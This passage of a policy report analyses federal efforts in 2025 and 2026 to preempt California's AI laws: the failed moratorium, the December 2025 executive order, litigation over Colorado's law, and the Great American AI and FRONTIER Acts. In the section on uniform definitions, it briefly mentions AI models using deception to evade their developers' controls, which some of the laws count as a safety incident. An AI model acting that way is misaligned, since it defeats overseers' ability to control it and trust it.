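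On this test, the moratorium looks more like the airline statute. Congress has power over interstate commerce in AI, and the House text would in effect have given AI companies a right to operate free of state rules aimed at AI. Federal laws on discrimination and deceptive practices would still have applied to these companies, which weakens the possible objection that the airlines' freedom came with federal constraints. A court would probably have upheld the moratorium for state laws governing private companies, so calling it "likely unconstitutional" was an overstatement.

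The legislators had a better argument about rules for the state's own use of AI. If California forbade its police to use facial recognition software bought from a private vendor, a federal ban on enforcing that rule would control how California runs its police, which is hard to describe as regulating private conduct. The Supreme Court faced a similar problem in *Nixon v. Missouri Municipal League* (2004). The Telecommunications Act of 1996 prevented states from excluding "any entity" from the telephone business, and Missouri had excluded its own towns. The Court interpreted "any entity" narrowly and let Missouri's law stand. A court could have interpreted the moratorium as narrowly and avoided the constitutional question.

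*Murphy* matters less to the June 25 Senate version because a state can refuse a grant. But Congress cannot use grants to coerce states. In *NFIB v. Sebelius* (2012), the Court held that Congress could not threaten to withhold all of a state's existing Medicaid money, which was more than a tenth of an average state's budget, to make the state expand the program. Broadband grants are a far smaller share, so a state would have struggled to show coercion even if Cantwell was right that its full allocation was at risk.

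### From 215–214 to 99–1

The House vote on the budget bill shows very little about support for preemption, because the House never voted on the moratorium separately. The bill passed 215 to 214, and the two Republicans who voted no, Thomas Massie and Warren Davidson, objected to the deficit. Marjorie Taylor Greene of Georgia voted yes without noticing the AI clause, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Overwhelmingly Strikes AI Regulation Moratorium From Bill*. When she learned of it, she threatened to oppose the bill if it came back from the Senate with the moratorium still in it. Republican leaders had to take such threats seriously because the bill had passed by only one vote.

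The Texas Tribune (2025) named Marsha Blackburn, Josh Hawley, Rand Paul and Ron Johnson as the moratorium's most ardent Republican opponents in the Senate. Paul objected to federal overreach, and Blackburn wanted to protect children and musicians. Conservative activists outside Congress distrusted technology companies. One of them, Mike Davis, warned that the moratorium would let platforms censor conservatives, according to Axios' *Where the dividing lines fall on the state AI pause* (2025). Seventeen Republican governors also opposed the moratorium.

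The link to broadband funding had helped Cruz get the moratorium through the Byrd rule, but it also let opponents warn rural states that their share of $42 billion was at risk. Axios' *How advocates killed the AI moratorium* (2025) concluded that the tactic had backfired. President Trump did not campaign publicly for the provision, although Lutnick and David Sacks, his AI adviser, did. Davis told the Associated Press that he had texted Trump advising him to stay neutral, according to Broadband Breakfast's *How a GOP Rift Over Tech Regulation Doomed a Ban* (2025).

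Blackburn had earlier proposed a two-year pause, and on June 29 she accepted Cruz's five-year compromise. She withdrew her support the next night, saying that its language was "not acceptable to those who need these protections the most," and joined Cantwell in an amendment to delete the moratorium. Cruz said the compromise would have "passed easily" if she had kept to it.

The numbers make that doubtful, but her vote still mattered. An amendment needs a simple majority, so a tie fails. If all 47 Democrats and the four Republican opponents had voted to delete the moratorium, they would have won 51 to 49. Without Blackburn, they would have had 50 votes. The Tribune reported only that most Democrats appeared to be on board, and John Cornyn of Texas also had doubts, so either side might have won narrowly.

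After Blackburn withdrew, Cruz stopped defending the provision. He suggested adopting her amendment by voice vote, which does not record individual votes, but she asked for a roll call (Axios, *Senate strips AI moratorium*, 2025). He acknowledged that many colleagues "would prefer not to vote on this matter" (Brodkin, *Ted Cruz plan to punish states that regulate AI shot down*, 2025). Shortly after 4 a.m. on July 1, the Senate adopted the amendment 99 to 1, with Cruz in favor. Thom Tillis of North Carolina cast the only vote to keep the moratorium. He had just announced his retirement and opposed the wider budget bill, but neither fact explains his vote on the amendment. Later that day the Senate passed the rest of the bill 51 to 50.

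Opponents saw the vote as a rejection of preemption. Alexandra Reeve Givens of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a policy group, called it a "resounding rebuke" in Gross (2025), *Senate votes 99-1 to remove AI moratorium from megabill*. Governors, attorneys general and activists had campaigned for weeks, giving senators good reason to think the moratorium was unpopular. Cruz had also narrowed it repeatedly without winning over its critics, so bad drafting cannot be the only reason it failed.

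Yet the 99 votes included Cruz and others who had supported the moratorium until that night. Once it was going to lose, a Republican gained nothing by opposing his own governor in a recorded vote. Party leaders were also still short of the votes to pass the budget bill, as The Washington Times (2025) reported that morning, and needed to avoid another quarrel. The rough count from before the compromise collapsed is more informative, and it suggests the Senate was split almost evenly over this particular moratorium.

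Not all the senators who defeated the moratorium rejected preemption. Cantwell said the vote would let Congress work on a national framework. In *On AI, Congress Just Provided a Huge Win*, Blackburn (2025) defended the states' right to act, but only until Congress passed "federally preemptive legislation" such as her Kids Online Safety Act. She objected to displacing state protections before federal ones existed, and the 99–1 vote is better evidence of that view than of a general commitment to state regulation.

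## Attempts to override state AI laws since July 2025

By the time SB 53, SB 243 and AB 316 took effect on January 1, 2026, supporters of preemption had tried twice more to override such laws. In November 2025, House Republican leaders looked for a way to add a new ban to the annual defense bill. After that failed, President Trump signed an executive order on December 11 directing federal agencies to act against state AI laws. In 2026, members of Congress drafted bills that combined preemption with federal safety rules, which the moratorium had lacked.

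### What the executive order could do

An executive order is an instruction from the President to the executive branch. The Supremacy Clause gives the Constitution, federal statutes and treaties priority over state law, but it does not list executive orders. To displace a state law, a President needs either a court to strike it down or an agency to override it using power Congress has already granted.

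Trump's order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), assigned tasks under existing law to the Justice Department, the Commerce Department, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). It did not repeal any state laws. Trump justified the order partly by the cost to startups of complying with fifty sets of rules. He also objected to a Colorado law against algorithmic discrimination, which he said might force models to produce false results.

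The Commerce Department had until March 11, 2026 to publish a list of "onerous" state laws. It had to include any law that required AI models to alter truthful outputs, or that might force companies to disclose information in violation of the First Amendment. The order named only Colorado's law, as Axios noted in *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026). The law firm Morrison Foerster (2025) could not tell whether SB 243 would be on the list. SB 53, which requires developers to publish their safety frameworks, was a more obvious candidate. In June, the Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a group that litigates for free enterprise, reported that the department had still not published the list.

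Being on the list would have had no legal effect by itself. In *March 2026 Federal Deadlines That Will Reshape the AI Regulatory Landscape*, Baker Botts advised companies that California's AI laws would remain enforceable until a court issued an injunction, which would require a lawsuit and could take years.

The delay also held up the FCC, whose deadline ran from the list's publication. Trump wanted the commission to consider a federal reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that would preempt conflicting state laws. This proposed standard was the order's most direct threat to SB 53, because a valid federal regulation overrides conflicting state law as a federal statute does. The standard would not have affected AB 316 or most of SB 243.

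However, the FCC's authority to adopt such a standard is doubtful. Congress gave the commission power over communication by wire and radio, and a federal appeals court held in January 2025 that it could not regulate broadband providers as common carriers. Its power over software that runs on those providers' networks must be weaker. Bonta filed a comment with the FCC in December 2025 opposing preemption.

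The FTC had to explain when its ban on deceptive practices preempts state laws that require changes to truthful outputs. Such a policy statement does not bind courts, and the FTC Act does not expressly preempt state consumer law. The preemption theory also fits California's laws poorly, because a reminder that a chatbot is not human is true, and neither SB 53 nor AB 316 requires particular answers from a model.

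The order also returned to broadband funding. States with listed laws would lose access to BEAD money left over after paying for networks, "to the maximum extent allowed by Federal law." Other agencies had to consider limiting discretionary grants to states that promised not to enforce their AI laws while receiving the money.

Cruz had wanted Congress to impose a similar condition, and Congress had refused. The refusal matters because conditions on federal grants need a basis in statute. In *City and County of San Francisco v. Trump* (2018), the appeals court that covers California held that the President could not withhold grants from cities over their immigration policies without authorization from Congress. The administration's best reply is that the BEAD statute gives the Commerce Department some discretion over how states use their grants. This is probably why Trump wanted the funding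 notice to describe how state AI laws threaten broadband. By June the department had not issued that notice either.

If California accepted such a condition, the promise would restrain Attorney General Rob Bonta, who enforces SB 53's penalties. It would not stop a parent from suing under SB 243 or a plaintiff from relying on AB 316, because he cannot cancel rights the legislature gave to private people.

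States kept legislating despite the threat of losing money. *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (Levy, 2026) found that states were increasingly regulating AI six months after the order, though with narrower bills than those governors had earlier blocked.

### Suing the states

The Justice Department was the only agency to meet its deadline. On January 9, 2026, it set up a task force whose sole job is to challenge state AI laws in court.

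The federal government's first target was Colorado's SB24-205, which requires companies to guard against algorithmic discrimination in decisions such as lending, admissions and hiring. Elon Musk's xAI sued on April 9 to block the law, and the government joined the case about two weeks later. According to Barnes & Thornburg's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado's Algorithmic Discrimination Law*, the government alleges that the law violates the Equal Protection Clause by compelling and authorizing discrimination based on race, sex and religion. The Justice Department pointed to the law's exception for algorithms designed to promote diversity or redress past discrimination.

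Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* reports that xAI then agreed not to seek a preliminary injunction until Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, finished writing rules under the law. Weiser agreed not to enforce the law against xAI until the court ruled on the injunction request.

Colorado was meanwhile preparing to revise the law. When the Miami Herald (2026) covered the case in April, legislation was expected within days. AI Law Wiki (2026), a less reliable source than the court papers, describes a compromise bill that drops the mandatory bias audits and disclosures and delays the law until January 2027. These changes would remove much of what the lawsuit challenges, so the case could end without a ruling on how far states may regulate AI.

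A federal victory in Colorado would have little effect on the three California laws, none of which deals with bias or makes an exception for diversity. Proskauer's *Federal Government Intervenes in Case Seeking to Invalidate Colorado AI Law* (2026) describes the Colorado case as the federal government's first attempt to invalidate a state AI law since the order. If so, the government had not sued California over its AI laws by late April.

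SB 53 would be the easiest of the three to attack. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court held that California had probably violated the First Amendment by making social media companies report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech and disinformation. The Justice Department could argue that requiring a company to publish a framework on catastrophic risk likewise forces it to take a position on a contested subject. California would answer that courts are more lenient when a law requires factual statements about a company's own product, and that developers write these frameworks themselves. The duty to report safety incidents to the state is easier to defend. If the government won, an injunction against Bonta would be enough to suspend SB 53's penalties.

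The order's claim that states regulate beyond their borders is a weaker ground for challenging their laws. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court let California set animal welfare standards for pork sold in the state, even though nearly all the affected farms were elsewhere. SB 53 also applies the same rules to developers inside and outside California.

An injunction would achieve less against SB 243, because private plaintiffs enforce it. In *Whole Woman's Health v. Jackson* (2021), the Supreme Court held that abortion clinics seeking to block a Texas law enforced through private lawsuits could not sue the state's judges or its attorney general. A chatbot company sued by a family could still raise the First Amendment as a defense, though a requirement to say truthfully that a chatbot is not human should survive.

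AB 316 would be even harder to challenge. It requires no disclosures and applies only when a defendant tries to blame the AI. States generally decide which defenses their negligence law allows.

### The defense bill and the White House framework

Congress can override all three laws at once. It passes a defense bill every year, so members often attach provisions that might fail alone. Quinlan (2025), in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*, reported on November 19 that Republicans were again circulating language to block state enforcement. The Byrd rule did not apply to the defense bill, but Republicans needed Democratic votes to pass it, which they had not needed for the budget bill. Bonta wrote to Congress that month opposing the plan, and the final defense bill did not include preemption.

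In his December order, Trump told two advisers to draft a law that would preempt conflicting state rules. He barred them from proposing to override state laws on child safety, most data center rules, or state governments' own use of AI. These limits applied only to the proposed legislation, so the Justice Department could still sue over a child safety law. The White House published its legislative framework in March 2026. Blackburn, who had wanted federal protections in place before Congress displaced state ones, produced a draft bill the same month.

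A statute that followed the order's limits would have spared SB 243's protections for children, but not necessarily its rules for adult users. SB 53 and AB 316 fit none of the listed exemptions.

### Federal safety rules in exchange for preemption

On June 4, 2026, Obernolte and Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. It would have barred states for three years from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models" (Law360, *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*). In return, developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue would have had to publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risk (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026).

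The draft covered fewer kinds of law than the 2025 moratorium and would have lasted for less time. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* concluded that it would not apply after a model's deployment and would not affect general laws or laws on companion chatbots. SB 243 would therefore have survived. AB 316 probably would have too, since it deals with harm that AI has already caused, though a developer might have argued that a liability rule naming developers targets development.

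The draft was stricter than the moratorium in one respect, because it would have barred states from even passing new laws on AI development during the three years. It would probably have overridden SB 53's publishing and reporting duties. Trahan's office said the draft would also preempt a California law on disclosing training data, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

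The case for a single national standard is stronger for the most powerful models than for AI in general. A developer trains one model and releases it across the country, and the harm from a cyberattack or a pathogen would not be confined to one state. The federal government has intelligence about such threats that states lack. California can penalize a developer for breaking its own safety framework, but it can hardly stop a dangerous model from reaching the rest of the country.

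Uniform definitions would help too. New York has its own frontier AI law, the RAISE Act. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* shows how small differences in wording can change what a developer must report. Under the federal draft, for example, an event could count as a critical safety incident without causing actual harm. Unlike the state laws, the draft did not count a model's use of deception to evade its developer's controls.

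Still, the cost of the patchwork of state laws is a weaker argument here than it was in 2025, because the companies with the heaviest duties under SB 53 can afford to comply with three similar statutes. The June draft also covered only developers with revenue above $50 million, so a well-funded laboratory with no product yet could have escaped both the federal rules and SB 53.

Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the draft the best federal safety framework yet proposed for frontier AI, but thought its preemption of state laws made it harmful on balance. The co-chairs of the House Democrats' AI commission, including Ted Lieu of California, said the draft "cannot serve as the basis for productive dialogue," according to Tech Policy Press' *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*.

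### The July FRONTIER Act

Seven weeks later, Obernolte and Trahan introduced a shorter bill, the FRONTIER Act, with two more Republicans and two more Democrats. Obernolte's office again argued for uniform standards instead of differing rules across the fifty states in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026).

The new bill addressed several objections. It covered anyone who had trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, whatever their revenue, and it counted deception by a model as a possible safety incident. Its stricter duties started at $50 million in revenue for developers that had also spent at least $1 billion on AI over three years, so they would have applied to some companies that SB 53's heaviest duties do not cover.

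It also required more than SB 53 did. Representative Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) lists annual independent audits, penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day, and authority for the Commerce Department to suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. State attorneys general could have chosen to receive reports and enforce the audit and reporting rules, so Bonta could have penalized developers under federal law.

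The bill would have barred states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers concerning catastrophic-risk transparency, outside audits or incident reports. California could have argued that SB 53's obligations were not new because the law was already in force. But Trahan's summary names SB 53 as a law the clause was "aimed at," and developers would have cited that in court. SB 53's whistleblower protections would have been more likely to survive because they are not on the bill's list of preempted subjects.

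The bill preserved laws protecting minors, rules for companies that deploy AI, and general laws. SB 243 falls at least partly into the first two categories. The ban would not have covered AB 316, because AB 316 sets no rules on transparency, audits or reporting. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that supported the bill, stressed that the bill left states in charge of how people deploy and use AI.

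Timing was still a weakness in the US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), because large developers would have had at least a year after enactment to publish a framework and hire an auditor. SB 53's framework duty could have lapsed before the federal one began, unless the preemption clause had taken effect equally late. The Commerce Department could also have raised the bill's computing threshold but not lowered it. As developers learned to train capable models with less computing power, more of those models could have fallen outside the law.

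Senate negotiators were working on a separate bill. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) described a draft that would have given AI companies a duty of care, let the government block unsafe models, and overridden state AI laws. A federal duty of care could have threatened AB 316 more than either House proposal would have, because defendants might have argued that Congress had taken over deciding when AI companies are liable. In October, *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reported that the Senate talks appeared far from a deal. Some Democrats feared that Republicans would push a bill through after the November elections, before the new Congress took office.

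### The position in December 2026

By December 4, the main proposals had dropped preemption of stronger state laws. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three of them. Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. Obernolte had not formally joined the new version, but Trahan was still talking to him. Senator Adam Schiff of California introduced the MONITOR Act, which would require federal approval before a company released an advanced model.

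The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from two House Democrats and one Republican, would put government evaluators inside AI companies. It would also make developers liable when their models take unintended actions against third parties, which would go considerably further than AB 316. Most of the draft's measures would not take effect for 18 months, and until then SB 53 would continue to apply without comparable federal rules.

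| Proposal | SB 53 | SB 243 | AB 316 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act, June 2026 | Publishing and reporting duties probably blocked for three years | Survives | Probably survives |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Same duties targeted, though "new" leaves room for argument; whistleblower rules probably survive | Survives | Survives |
| Revised FRONTIER Act, MONITOR Act and SAFE AI Act draft | Survives where stricter than federal law | Survives where stricter than federal law | Survives where stricter than federal law |

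None of these bills is law, and any that Congress does not pass by early January 2027 must be reintroduced in the next Congress. Democrats will then hold at least 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). They will need Republican votes to end debate in the Senate, and far more to override a veto. Trump has asked Congress to preempt state AI laws and could refuse to sign a bill that does not.

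Democrats could also disagree among themselves over preemption. Three sponsored the July FRONTIER Act, which contains a preemption clause, while others rejected the June draft outright. Democrats also won six more governorships, for a total of thirty, and Lau and colleagues expect that states may move faster than Congress.
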